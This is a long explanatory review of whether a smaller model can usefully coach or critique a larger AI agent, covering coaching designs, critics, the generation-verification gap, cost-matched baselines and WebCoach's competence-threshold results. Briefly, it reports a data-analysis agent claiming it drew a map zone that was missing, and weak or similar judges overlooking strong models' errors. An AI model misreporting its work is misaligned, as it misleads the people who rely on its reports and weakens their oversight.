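# Can a smaller model usefully coach a larger one? Capability thresholds in guiding AI agents while they work

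## What does it mean for one model to coach another while it works?

In work on AI agents, coaching means that one model advises a second while the second works on a task. The advice is ordinary text, such as a plan, a hint, or a warning that the last few attempts all failed for the same reason. It does not change either model's weights.

A stronger model is the obvious choice of coach, and the main objection to it is the price. It is much less clear whether a coach can help an agent at least as capable as itself. Users cannot retrain many of the best models, because they are available only as a paid service, but they can run a small model of their own and put its advice in front of the large one. This could be a cheap way to improve an expensive model, or users could end up paying for a second model that mostly hinders the first. The result may also depend on the agent. The edge-of-competence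 hypothesis holds that guidance helps most when the agent can nearly do the task alone.

### Agents, runs and coaches

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. Inference time is the period after training, when people use the model and its weights normally stay fixed.

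An agent is a model that works on a task over one or more steps. *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) defines agents as "models using tools in loops". A surrounding program, the harness, calls the model, carries out the action the model writes (a search, a command, a click), and calls the model again with the result. An action and its result make up a step, and the full sequence of steps is a run, or trajectory.

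Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, write the agent's situation at step *t* as a list of everything in front of it:

*s*ₜ = (*p*, *x*, *a*₀, *o*₀, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁)

Here *p* is the standing instructions, *x* is the task, each *a* is an action and each *o* is the resulting observation. The coach reads *s*ₜ and adds a comment *c*ₜ, and the agent chooses its next action from both. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of feedback for agents, distinguishes this inference-time guidance, which only informs the agent's next action, from training-time methods, which change its parameters.

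A critic is a second model that judges the agent's work by giving a score, predicting a failure or writing a critique. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) distinguishes a judge, which measures how well a model did, from a coach, which gives guidance on doing better, though it does so for a training setting. In practice one model often does both jobs, and several papers call their model a critic even though most of what the agent receives from it is advice.

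### Where a second model can step in

In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested small coaches, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on six larger coding agents. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from 12 Python projects. For each task, the agent got the report and the code, had up to 150 steps to work, and succeeded if its edited code passed tests it never saw.

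A coach can start helping before the other model takes its first step. In the simplest design from *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a small model reads the task and writes advice, and the large model starts work with both the task and the advice. For a bug fix, the advice might suggest which files to search first. The coach hasn't seen anything go wrong yet, so it can only anticipate problems.

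Hints given during a run can address mistakes the agent has actually made. In one of Gandhi and colleagues' Django cases, the agent was inserting a method with a command that appended text wherever a pattern matched, so each new match silently added another copy. The coach pointed out the repetition and the poor choice of tool, and suggested writing the text as one block. The agent then fixed the bug, which it had failed to do alone. In a second case, from the mathematics library SymPy, a missing module stopped the agent from running any code to check its work. The coach identified the import as the cause and recommended reading the source directly.

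Systems differ in how they decide when to give such hints. Gandhi and colleagues' coach commented every 5 or 10 steps. Polezhaev and colleagues gave the agent a tool for requesting advice, with at most three requests per run. *WebCoach* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) left the decision to the coach, which stays silent unless it predicts failure or has a record of a faster route. In the paper's example, the agent has to find a blue iPhone 12 Pro online and put it in the cart. A typical hint is to avoid a "Next" button that trapped earlier agents in a loop.

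A second model can also rewind the agent's work. *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of intervening. The online method inserts a message during the run. In the offline method, a monitor waits until the run ends and, before anyone accepts the result, rewinds it to a chosen step, inserts the message there and has the agent redo the rest. Rewinding needs an environment that can be restored, which is easy for a folder of code or a simulated shop but much harder for a real order that has already gone through.

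Later still, the coach can comment on a draft. Asawa and colleagues tested a version in which the large model makes a first attempt, the small one criticises it, and the large one revises. They found this worked better on complex tasks and argue that starting from the draft gives some protection against harmful advice.

Finally, a critic can pick one of several attempts after the agent has finished them. Researchers call a model that scores whole attempts an outcome reward model, and one that scores individual steps a process reward model. Picking the best attempt can raise the success rate without giving the agent any guidance, so it counts as criticism but not as coaching.

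Advising is also hard to separate from doing the work. Gandhi and colleagues told their coaches to give only high-level direction. When they lifted that restriction for a strong coach, Claude Opus 4.6, the agent solved 32 of 50 tasks instead of 22. But in 23 of the 50, more than 30% of the lines in the final patch were copied from the coach, compared with one task in 50 under the restriction. Much of the improvement came from the coach's own programming. A coach weaker than its agent has less programming skill to contribute, which is one reason to examine the content of the advice as well as the final score.

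### How a coach learns

Some coaches are ordinary models prompted to give advice. Others are trained for the job. Gandhi and colleagues trained their coaches to imitate critiques written by Claude Opus 4.6, then trained the smaller one further on pairs of critiques that Opus had ranked. Neither stage took into account whether the agent went on to fix the bug. In the narrower sense, a trained coach is one that learns from the agent's results through reinforcement learning. The coach produces many outputs, each output is rewarded according to the agent's success, and the training procedure adjusts only the coach's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

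To train a coach, Polezhaev and colleagues pause an agent's practice run at a random step, have the coach write 16 comments on that situation, and let the agent finish the task after each. Training then raises the probability of the comments that led to success relative to those that didn't, so no human has to label good advice. In one test, the agent and the coach started as the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, and the task was MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require combining two to four facts. The agent succeeded 21.6% of the time alone, 23.3% with an untrained copy of itself as coach, and 46.9% with the trained coach. So a coach need not be larger than its agent to help, at least when the agent is small and the coach has practised on the same kind of question.

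### The usual direction of help

In most work that pairs a large model with a small one, the large model helps or directs the small one. In *MENTORCOLLAB* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a large model offers short stretches of reasoning at points where a small model would have continued differently, for an average gain of 3.0 percentage points. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), strong models built a harness of code, routing rules and format checks around a weaker one, and the best harness raised the weaker model's average score from 0.49 to 0.91. *Delegent* keeps the large model in charge and gives the small one tasks such as searching code and running tests, which cut the large model's cost on long coding tasks by 67% with no loss in tasks solved. When a small model coaches a large one, the advice goes the other way, and the coach can't rely on knowing more about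 the task.

### Three ways to be weaker

A weaker model may be able to coach a stronger one, because "weaker" has at least three meanings. The coach may have fewer parameters than the agent, score lower on the task when it works alone, or have less access to facts that bear on the task. People tend to assume that these go together.

A larger model can easily score lower than a smaller one. Polezhaev and colleagues measured 46.6% for Qwen3.8-27B working alone and 38.6% for the far larger Kimi K3 on MuSiQue questions with the source passages supplied. Wang and colleagues found a wider gap on a set of competition mathematics problems, where a model with 14 billion parameters scored 1.8% and one with 1.7 billion scored 40.0%. This happened because a limit of 512 tokens per answer cut the larger model off in the middle of its reasoning. With 2,048 tokens, the two scored about the same, at 45.0%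 and 45.4%. Scores depend on the test conditions, so a paper that ranks coach and agent by parameter count alone may have the order wrong for its own test.

Giving a model information can change its score without changing its weights. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) tested twelve models on questions from Japanese finance exams and found that most errors came from missing knowledge and few from calculation. The best model with downloadable weights trailed the leader by 12 points, but the gap shrank to about 4 once the models had a terminal and web access.

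A small coach can therefore have information that the larger model lacks, even if it is worse at everything else. Asawa and colleagues built a task in which GPT-5 wrote reviews for named users whose preferences were not in the prompt. A small adviser had learned those preferences from rewards during training. Across their personalisation tasks, such advisers raised GPT-5's reward from 40–60% to 85% or more. This makes a small model useful, but it isn't evidence that a worse reasoner can improve a better one's reasoning, because the adviser supplied information GPT-5 didn't have. The same caveat applies to *WebCoach*, whose 8-billion-parameter coach advises agents of up to 38 billion parameters but also reads summaries of the five most similar past runs, which the agent never sees.

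### Measuring the effect

The usual measure of a coach is the change, in percentage points, from the agent's baseline success rate, which is the share of tasks the agent completes without help. Relative changes look bigger. For example, Asawa and colleagues report in their abstract a 27.4% improvement for GPT-5.2 on a tax benchmark, where accuracy rose from 67.2% to 85.6%, a gain of 18.4 points. The test set had 25 cases.

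Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so a single comparison can mislead. Polezhaev and colleagues ran every task eight times. Li and colleagues compared their results with re-running from the same step without advice, because a second try alone changes some outcomes. A net gain also doesn't show how many runs the advice ruined. A gain of five percentage points might mean that advice rescued five runs in a hundred and ruined none, or that it rescued fifteen and ruined ten.

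Cost is harder to measure. Counting the agent's steps leaves out the coach's own reading and writing. With *WebCoach*, one agent's success rate rose from 47.3% to 61.4% and its average number of steps fell from 10.7 to 10.2, but the average time per task rose from 215 to 395 seconds. Counting tokens is better, though tokens differ in price. Gu and Lin paid $2 per million tokens for new input, $0.10 for input the provider had cached and $10 for output, so two runs with the same token total can cost very different amounts.

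An agent with a coach uses more computation than an agent without one, and extra computation often helps by itself, for example by letting an agent think longer or try again. A fair test therefore needs a compute-matched baseline, in which the unaided agent gets as much computation as the agent and coach use together. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) made an early version of this argument, after finding that elaborate coding agents did no better on a popular benchmark than simple strategies such as retrying. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports the same pattern in competitive programming, where repeated independent attempts solved more problems per dollar than agents that refined their work step by step.

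*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to coaching. It compared a team, in which one 7-billion-parameter model played planner, executor and critic, with the same model working alone. Both were allowed the same number of model calls for tuning their prompts. On 134 household tasks in a text simulation, the team succeeded on 76.9% and the single agent on 75.4%, but the team used 1.8 times as many calls per task in the final test. The team solved nine tasks that the single agent failed and failed seven that it solved. Because the results differed on only 16 tasks, the test could have missed a modest benefit. The critic was also the same model as the executor, so it brought no knowledge or training of its own. The result is therefore evidence against simply adding roles, but much weaker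 evidence against using a coach with different knowledge or training.

Most other comparisons at equal budgets have similar results. *PACE* (2026) reviews several, including one in which sampling many answers and taking a vote matched or beat debate between models in 93% of settings. Budgets are hard to match because the token counts that providers report are unreliable, so *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) equalises the number of thinking tokens requested.

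Sometimes the objection doesn't apply, because the coach saves more than it costs. For one of Gandhi and colleagues' agents, an 8-billion-parameter coach raised the share of bugs fixed from 20.0% to 25.2%, while the average cost of agent and coach together fell from $0.08 to $0.03 per task because the agent needed fewer steps. Retrying also isn't always possible. It works in programming contests because a judge tests each submission, but an agent that has ordered the wrong phone may not get a second attempt.

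## What could a weaker model tell a stronger one?

A coach that is worse at a task than its agent can still pass on information the agent lacks, and this depends little on how capable the coach is. It can also notice mistakes that it couldn't have avoided itself, because checking work is often easier than doing it. Small critics have improved much larger agents in several experiments, but this kind of help is less dependable because critics of every size struggle with the mistakes that strong agents still make.

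### Information the agent lacks

WebCoach's records of past runs are this kind of information, and so are the user preferences that Asawa and colleagues' advisers learned. A coach could also hold rules that the task doesn't state, such as a shop's refund policy. The coach only has to pass on the right fact while the agent can still use it.

It is less obvious what a coach can contribute when it sees only what the agent sees. *PACE* answers this for an ideal reader, meaning one that draws every valid conclusion from its evidence. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *S* the evidence that all the models share, and *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ the pieces of evidence that only one model or another holds. The mutual information I(*Y*; *X* | *S*) measures, in bits, how much learning *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y* on average for a reader who already has *S*. If *M* is everything the models write to each other, Proposition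 3.1 states:

if I(*Y*; *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ | *S*) = 0, then I(*Y*; *M* | *S*) = 0

In words, if the private evidence adds nothing to the shared evidence, then no conversation can add anything either, however long it runs.

The proof depends on what goes into the messages. Each model writes from the evidence it has, the messages it has received and some random choices, since language models sample their words. The random choices are unrelated to the answer, and once the reader has *S*, so is the private evidence. A message can't be more closely related to the answer than what it was made from, a rule called the data processing inequality. So once the reader has *S*, the messages don't change the odds on *Y*, and an ideal reader gives the same answer with or without them.

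The condition applies to all the private evidence taken together, because pieces that are useless separately can be decisive in combination. The paper's example uses three random bits and the exclusive-or operation. It is equivalent to tossing three fair coins and setting *Y* to 1 if the number of heads is odd and 0 if it is even. Someone who sees only the first coin has even odds of guessing *Y*. Seeing the second coin as well doesn't improve those odds, because *Y* still depends on the third. Seeing the third then determines *Y*, which provides one full bit of information. A coach that reports the second coin is therefore no help to an agent that holds only the first, but it gives the answer to an agent that holds the first and third. If the agent held only the first coin and two coaches held one of the others each, testing the coaches one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither had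 anything to offer.

In practice, a coach often has evidence that the agent lacks, even when both models read the same prompt. Training can store such evidence in the coach's weights, as it did with the user preferences. The theorem also assumes that the models get no feedback from outside tools, but a coach that runs the agent's code and reports the error is adding new information.

A more important limit is that no language model is an ideal reader. Suppose an agent has to factor 3,599 and a coach suggests trying 59. The hint adds no information in the technical sense, because the factors follow from the number itself, but it spares the agent a search. A model can likewise gain from a second model's work on the same evidence, from thinking longer, or from voting over several attempts. The theorem doesn't determine which of these is the best use of computation, so that has to be tested.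 In *PACE*'s experiment on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, debate between instances of an open-weight model scored 1.5 percentage points below a vote that used as many tokens.

Private evidence doesn't guarantee a gain either, because the models still have to share, understand and combine it. *PACE* also tested debate on Hidden Profile, a task that splits the relevant facts between the participants. The debaters beat a pool of independent answers that had a smaller budget, but they did worse than a placebo whose messages had mismatched content, and worse than random guessing among the four options. This result covers only one model on one task, but it suggests that an agent may fail to use even a well-informed coach's advice.

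### Checking can be easier than doing

You can check a finished sudoku in a minute, however long it took to fill in. Researchers call the difference between a model's ability to produce answers and its ability to judge them the generation-verification gap. They usually call the agent a generator or solver and the critic a verifier. Most of their experiments use single answers to questions, which are simpler than long runs.

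Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap for any pair of models. The agent answers each question many times, the critic filters the answers, and the gap is the success rate of the answers that survive minus the success rate of all of them. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use a close relative called verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the agent's accuracy. It estimates what happens if the agent keeps trying until the critic accepts. If *p* is the agent's accuracy, *a* the chance that the critic accepts a correct answer and *b* the chance that it accepts a wrong one, then:

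gain = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*) − *p*

For any agent that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, this is positive exactly when *a* is greater than *b*. So the critic only has to accept correct answers more often than wrong ones, and the agent has to be able to try again. The critic doesn't need to be as capable as the agent, or even able to solve the task.

Theory also suggests that a model can learn to judge answers it can't produce. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) considers critics whose scores come from the probabilities that a language model assigns to answers. Such a critic can learn to judge correctly without the model's probability of producing a correct answer growing by more than a constant factor, so a probability that starts out negligible can stay negligible.

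The size of the gap between producing a good answer and recognising one depends on the kind of task. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three kinds. Sudoku has a computational gap, because finding a solution takes a search and checking it doesn't. The aesthetic gap comes from taste, since people recognise great prose that they couldn't write. The factual gap is the difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list.

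Lu and colleagues measured gains across 37 models and nine benchmarks, and found larger gains in mathematics, logic puzzles and sudoku than in general and scientific knowledge. A model needs much the same knowledge to check a chemical claim as to make one.

A check that is easy in theory can still be too hard for a small model. Song and colleagues gave Qwen-2 models 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles and had each model filter its own answers. Filtering raised the 72-billion-parameter model's success rate from 8.8% to about 26%, but made almost no difference for the models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Song and colleagues suggest that even a simple check takes some reasoning, and that small models are better at checking arithmetic because they have seen more examples of it in training.

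On trivia questions, the same study found gaps below one percentage point at every size. Davidson and colleagues did find a factual gap when they taught invented facts to eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models learned to recognise each fact before they could recall it, and further training on unrelated material damaged recall more than recognition. Frontier models showed the same pattern on real data such as old basketball scores. The two findings are compatible because the factual gap appears only when a model has seen a fact a few times, and disappears once it has seen it often. Song and colleagues also had models judge their own wrong answers, which are harder to reject than false statements someone else made up.

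A small model acting as a coach may therefore recognise a fact that it couldn't have supplied, but the larger agent can probably recognise it too. Recognition can also be outdated even when recall is not. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a newer version, the models gave the new answer when asked, but confirmed both the old and the new one as correct. A critic with this problem would approve an agent's outdated answer.

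### What small critics have achieved

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest differences in size between a critic and the agent it helped. The critic, DataPRM, had 4 billion parameters, and the agent, Qwen3-235B-A22B, had 235 billion. The agent wrote and ran code to answer questions about data files. It made 16 attempts at each question in the DABStep benchmark, and the critic scored every step and picked the attempt with the best scores. This gave 40.9% correct answers, compared with 38.0% for a majority vote over the same attempts and 39.8% when the larger model did the scoring itself.

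Much larger general-purpose critics did worse than the vote. One with 32 billion parameters reached 34.2%, and one with 72 billion, built for mathematics, reached 29.1%. Qiu and colleagues traced this to two kinds of misjudgement. The general critics missed silent errors, where code runs without an error message but gives a wrong result. In one case, the agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a map, and the critic accepted this although the zone was missing. The general critics also penalised harmless exploration, such as when an agent guessed a column name, got an error message and then looked up the right one.

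DataPRM can run code to inspect the data, and it gives a middle score to mistakes that the agent can still correct. A version that only reasoned about the text reached 38.9%. Access to the data raised this to 39.8%, and the middle score raised it to 40.9%. The critic's advantage therefore comes partly from being able to learn things about the data that the agent never looked up.

The critic's results don't come from its 4 billion parameters alone. Larger models labelled most of its 7,000 training examples, using categories that human experts had checked, and it can call other models to read images and long documents. It also used about 21,000 tokens per judgement, three times as many as the 32-billion-parameter critic. The gains are also modest. On a second benchmark, with 78 tasks, the critic's choices solved 20 and the majority vote solved 18.

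A critic can also choose between actions during a run. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) tested this on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The agent and critic were both 3-billion-parameter models, but the critic had learned from 10,000 practice runs how often each action led to success. At every turn of the test, the agent proposed 16 actions and the critic chose one. This raised the success rate from 73.9% to 84.3% for an agent early in training, and from 88.1% to 91.0% for the final agent, a difference of four games out of 134. *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) applies the same design to software, with a lightweight critic that ranks a coding agent's possible next actions.

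Choosing an answer is easier than explaining what is wrong with one. Written criticism has to point the agent towards a correction, and a bad suggestion can spoil work that was already right. Training a separate model to write criticism goes back at least to *RL4F* (2023), which used rewards to train a critic whose comments would improve the answers of a fixed GPT-3.

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter critic based on Qwen2.5-Coder. They rewarded the critic when the agent, another copy of Qwen2.5-Coder, revised its program and the new version passed its tests. They then paired the critic with GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published. The table shows the percentage of programming problems solved. The last three columns give results with five rounds of criticism and revision.

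| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Coder alone | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with untrained Qwen critic | GPT-4o criticising itself | GPT-4o with trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (competition problems) | 7.9 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 25.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (recent problems) | 30.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 35.2 | 34.1 |
| MBPP+ (basic problems) | 77.8 | 77.7 | 76.1 | 76.6 | 77.9 |

The CodeContests results are the best evidence in this group that a weaker model can help a stronger one by criticism alone. The critic's base model solved fewer than half as many problems as GPT-4o, and the critic saw no test results when it wrote its comments. Five rounds of self-criticism did not improve GPT-4o's results, so extra rounds of revision don't explain the gain. The comparison was not fully compute-matched, however, because it had no baseline in which GPT-4o made several independent attempts.

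The other two benchmarks are less encouraging. Qwen2.5-Coder and GPT-4o were about equally good at them, so neither benchmark tests a clearly weaker critic. On LiveCodeBench the untrained critic did better than the trained one, and on MBPP+ the results hardly changed.

In the same study, with Qwen2.5-Coder as the agent on CodeContests, one round of plain self-criticism raised the success rate from 7.9% to 8.4%. Self-criticism using test results raised it to 11.8%. The trained critic also reached 11.8%, without seeing any test results, so on this benchmark training made up for the missing information.

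Xie and colleagues also paired untrained critics of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with agents of each of those sizes, and concluded that critics less capable than their agents typically hurt performance. Their figures support this only weakly. Of the three pairs with a smaller critic, one solved 9% fewer problems than the agent did alone, one solved the same number and one solved 30% more. The pattern of the percentages suggests that each agent solved only about ten problems alone, so a single problem changes a result by roughly ten percentage points.

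Broader comparisons are less favourable to small critics. Song and colleagues paired agents and critics of different sizes within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. The gain from criticism grew with the critic's size and shrank with the agent's, when the other model was held fixed. They found that a critic smaller than its agent might be cheaper, but a positive gain "cannot always be assured".

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models, including GPT-4o and open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, as both agents and critics. They compared GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as critics on mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B did nearly as well as GPT-4o when the problems were very easy or very hard, or when the agent was strong. Neither critic helped much in those cases, adding about ten percentage points at best. GPT-4o was clearly the better critic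 when weaker agents worked on problems of medium difficulty, where criticism helped most.

So a small critic can match a large one mainly where neither can improve the agent's work much. The exceptions in these experiments are critics trained specifically for the task, and the data-analysis critic also had access to the agent's files.

### Where checking fails

A critic has trouble judging answers to problems that it can't solve itself. Zhou and colleagues found that critics often work out their own solution and compare it with the agent's. When their own solution is wrong, they reject a correct answer. On hard problems, the critic's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of false rejections. Larger critics had trouble too. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65% as critics became more capable, compared with 50% for guessing.

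*Trust but Verify* (2026), in which one model repeatedly challenges another's reasoning, describes the same limit. A critic near the edge of its competence raises false objections and overlooks flawed arguments. The method worked well on graduate-level chemistry and physics questions, where the critic had enough knowledge to sustain its challenges.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated judges that mark an answer correct when it matches their own. Such a judge underrates every model better than itself, because it gives no credit for a correct answer to a question that it gets wrong. A weak coach that judged this way would push a stronger agent to abandon some of its correct answers. Weak coaches are safer when they can check an answer without solving the problem again, such as by running a test or looking up a record.

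The critic may also make the same mistake as the agent. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capability rises, and that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves.

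Asking more models doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the vote often confirmed a shared mistake.

A weak critic may have one advantage if it makes different mistakes from the agent. Lu and colleagues found that critics from a different model family helped most, and that the more a critic's solutions resembled the agent's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Models were poor critics of their own work, especially those with strong reasoning training. One likely reason is that these models already check themselves. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers, compared with 1–2%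 for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A small model from another family might therefore be a better critic than a second copy of the agent. But a less capable critic also makes more mistakes, and the study found that better problem-solvers tended to be better critics of other families' work.

The hardest limit to escape is that strong agents' mistakes are difficult to see. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, which has less than half as many parameters as Qwen2.5-72B. Suppose a critic receives 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, and accepts 90 of the correct ones. If it rejects 68 of the wrong answers, 90 of the 122 it accepts are correct, or 74%. If it rejects only 17, 90 of the 173 it accepts are correct, or 52%, barely better than the 50% without a critic.

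Weak agents tend to contradict themselves or make other surface errors, which a critic can catch without following the whole argument. Stronger agents make fewer of these errors. They may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the result reads like a correct solution. Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added the much larger Qwen3-235B. A small critic that does well with a mid-sized agent may therefore be little help to that agent's successor.

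A coach has to judge unfinished work, which can be harder than judging a finished answer. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that individual steps can be hard to check even when the final result is easy to check. Its example is a circuit of logic gates, where the task is to set every input so that the output is "true". Checking a complete setting only requires running the circuit. Checking whether the first few inputs are on the right track means working out whether any setting of the others would succeed, which in general is as hard as solving the puzzle. This is a worst-case result, and Choudhury's critic did learn to choose useful steps in household tasks. But a critic that can reliably judge a finished bug fix by running the tests may have no comparable way to tell at step 40 whether the agent is heading towards one.

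## Where does the idea of a competence threshold come from?

Research on human learning has two older versions of the idea. Vygotsky (1978), in *Vygotsky on the Zone of Proximal Development*, an excerpt from *Mind in Society*, described a range between what a child can solve alone and what the child can solve "under adult guidance or in collaboration with more capable peers". Teachers who follow this view set tasks within that range, because children don't need help with easier tasks and can't do harder ones even with help. The, second version concerns learners who already know the subject. Kalyuga, in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, explains that strong support suits beginners but may not help more knowledgeable learners, and may even set them back. The usual explanation is that experts use up working memory reconciling the instructions with what they already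 know.

Neither idea carries over directly to AI agents. Vygotsky's helper knows more than the child, while a coach may be weaker than its agent. Both ideas are also about learning, and an agent with fixed weights retains nothing once the advice is gone. The claim that help works within the zone is also true by definition. The edge-of-competence hypothesis, however, is falsifiable because it uses an agent's baseline success rate to define how close the agent is to doing the task. It predicts that coaching adds little when that rate is very low, more as it rises, and little again when it approaches 100%.

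Liu and colleagues proposed part of this in November 2025, to explain why WebCoach had helped two web agents and not a third.

### How WebCoach produces its advice

WebCoach adds a condenser, a memory and a coach to an existing agent. After every step, the agent logs what it saw and did. The condenser, a language model with at most 8 billion parameters, turns the log into a summary of three to five sentences. It also records whether the task has succeeded, failed or is still running, and lists the steps that worked or the mistakes that hindered it. An embedding model then converts the summary into a list of 1,536 numbers, chosen so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists.

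While the task is running, the summary goes only to the coach. WebCoach stores it in memory once the task ends, which keeps half-finished attempts out.

To find relevant past runs, WebCoach compares the embedding of the current run, **e**ₜ, with the embedding of each stored run, **e**ᵢ:

score = (**e**ₜ · **e**ᵢ) / (‖**e**ₜ‖ ‖**e**ᵢ‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. The coach receives the five stored runs with the highest scores. In the tests, the search skipped earlier runs of the same task so the coach couldn't repeat a known answer.

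At each step, the coach reads the current summary and the five old ones, and gives advice only if it predicts failure or finds a faster route in the memory. Signs of failure include loops, CAPTCHAs (tests meant to block automated visitors) and repeated error pages. WebCoach adds the advice, usually a sentence or two, to the agent's message history before the agent chooses its next action.

In one example, the agent had to list the colours of the HomePod mini, a speaker, on Apple's website. In one of the retrieved runs, an agent doing the same for a MacBook Air had found the right product page, but kept scrolling and returning to it without finding the colours. That run didn't contain the HomePod mini's colours, but it showed where an agent was likely to get stuck. The coach suggested looking for a "Choose your color" section and, if that failed, searching for the product's colours by name.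 The agent then listed five colours.

### The results behind the threshold

Liu and colleagues tested WebCoach on WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon, GitHub and Google Flights. The agents were two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Skywork-R1V3, with 38 billion. Each worked alone and then with three kinds of coaching. Two kinds used a frozen memory of GPT-4o's runs, with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen3-8B as coach. The third used Qwen3-8B as coach, with a memory that started empty and filled up with the agent's own runs. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

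| Agent | Alone | GPT-4o's runs, GPT-4o as coach | GPT-4o's runs, Qwen3-8B as coach | Own runs, Qwen3-8B as coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.8 | 28.8 | 29.1 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 49.5 | 54.7 | 56.5 | 57.1 |
| Skywork-R1V3-38B | 47.3 | 55.5 | 57.4 | 61.4 |

The 38B agent gained 14.1 percentage points when given a memory of its own runs (the paper's text gives 14.4, but its table doesn't support that figure). The 32B agent gained 7.6 points and the 7B agent lost 1.7. In their abstract, Liu and colleagues still describe the improvement as consistent across all three models.

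GPT-4o was no better a coach than Qwen3-8B. With the same memory, all three agents did slightly worse under GPT-4o, by 0.3 to 1.9 points, which is too little to show that the smaller coach was better. GPT-4o is certainly the better web agent, since it completed 65.3% of the tasks alone, more than any of the coached agents. If that ability didn't improve its coaching, perhaps most of the benefit came from the records, and the coach only had to pass on the relevant part. Liu and colleagues had considered training Qwen3-8B as a coach, but dropped the plan after this result.

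They suggested that the 7B agent didn't benefit because it was below a "cognitive threshold", under which an agent can't reason well enough to use lessons from other runs. An agent that can almost complete a task alone can use them, and a hint can keep it from making a bad high-level decision, such as repeating the same search. They concluded that guidance is worth more "at the boundary of partial competence rather than total ignorance".

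This is a reasonable guess, but the paper offers it as a post hoc hypothesis that none of the experiments were designed to test.

### How much of the pattern is chance?

With 643 tasks, a success rate can easily move by a few points between runs by luck. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For the difference between two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each from 643 tasks, it is:

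SE = √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/643 + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/643 )

A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be chance. The 7B agent with its own memory dropped by 1.7 points, which is less than one standard error (2.6 points). The standard error for each of the two larger agents is just under 2.8 points, so the 32B agent's gain is 2.7 standard errors and the 38B agent's is 5.1, which is very hard to explain by chance.

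The baseline success rate of the weakest agent, the 7B one, is uncertain. The main table puts it at 32.8%, but the paper's breakdown by website adds up to 221 successes out of 643, or 34.4%. With the higher figure, the drop when the agent uses its own memory is 3.3 points, still only 1.3 standard errors. The drops with GPT-4o's runs in memory become 5.6 and 5.3 points, each slightly more than two standard errors. GPT-4o's runs may therefore have hurt the 7B agent, but there is no good evidence that the agent's own memory did.

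These calculations assume that the result of each task is independent of the others, which is only roughly true. Coached and uncoached agents faced the same tasks, which tends to make the comparison more precise than calculated. But when a website changes its layout or starts blocking visitors, it affects dozens of tasks at once. On Wolfram Alpha, the 32B agent completed 24 of 46 tasks alone, 16 with GPT-4o as coach and 33 with Qwen3-8B as coach, although both coaches had the same memory. Either GPT-4o gave much worse advice about this site, or something else changed between the runs.

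Even so, the 7B agent seems to have responded differently from the others, and this difference is the solid part of the evidence for a threshold. Its change with its own memory was 2.4 standard errors below the 32B agent's and 4.2 below the 38B agent's.

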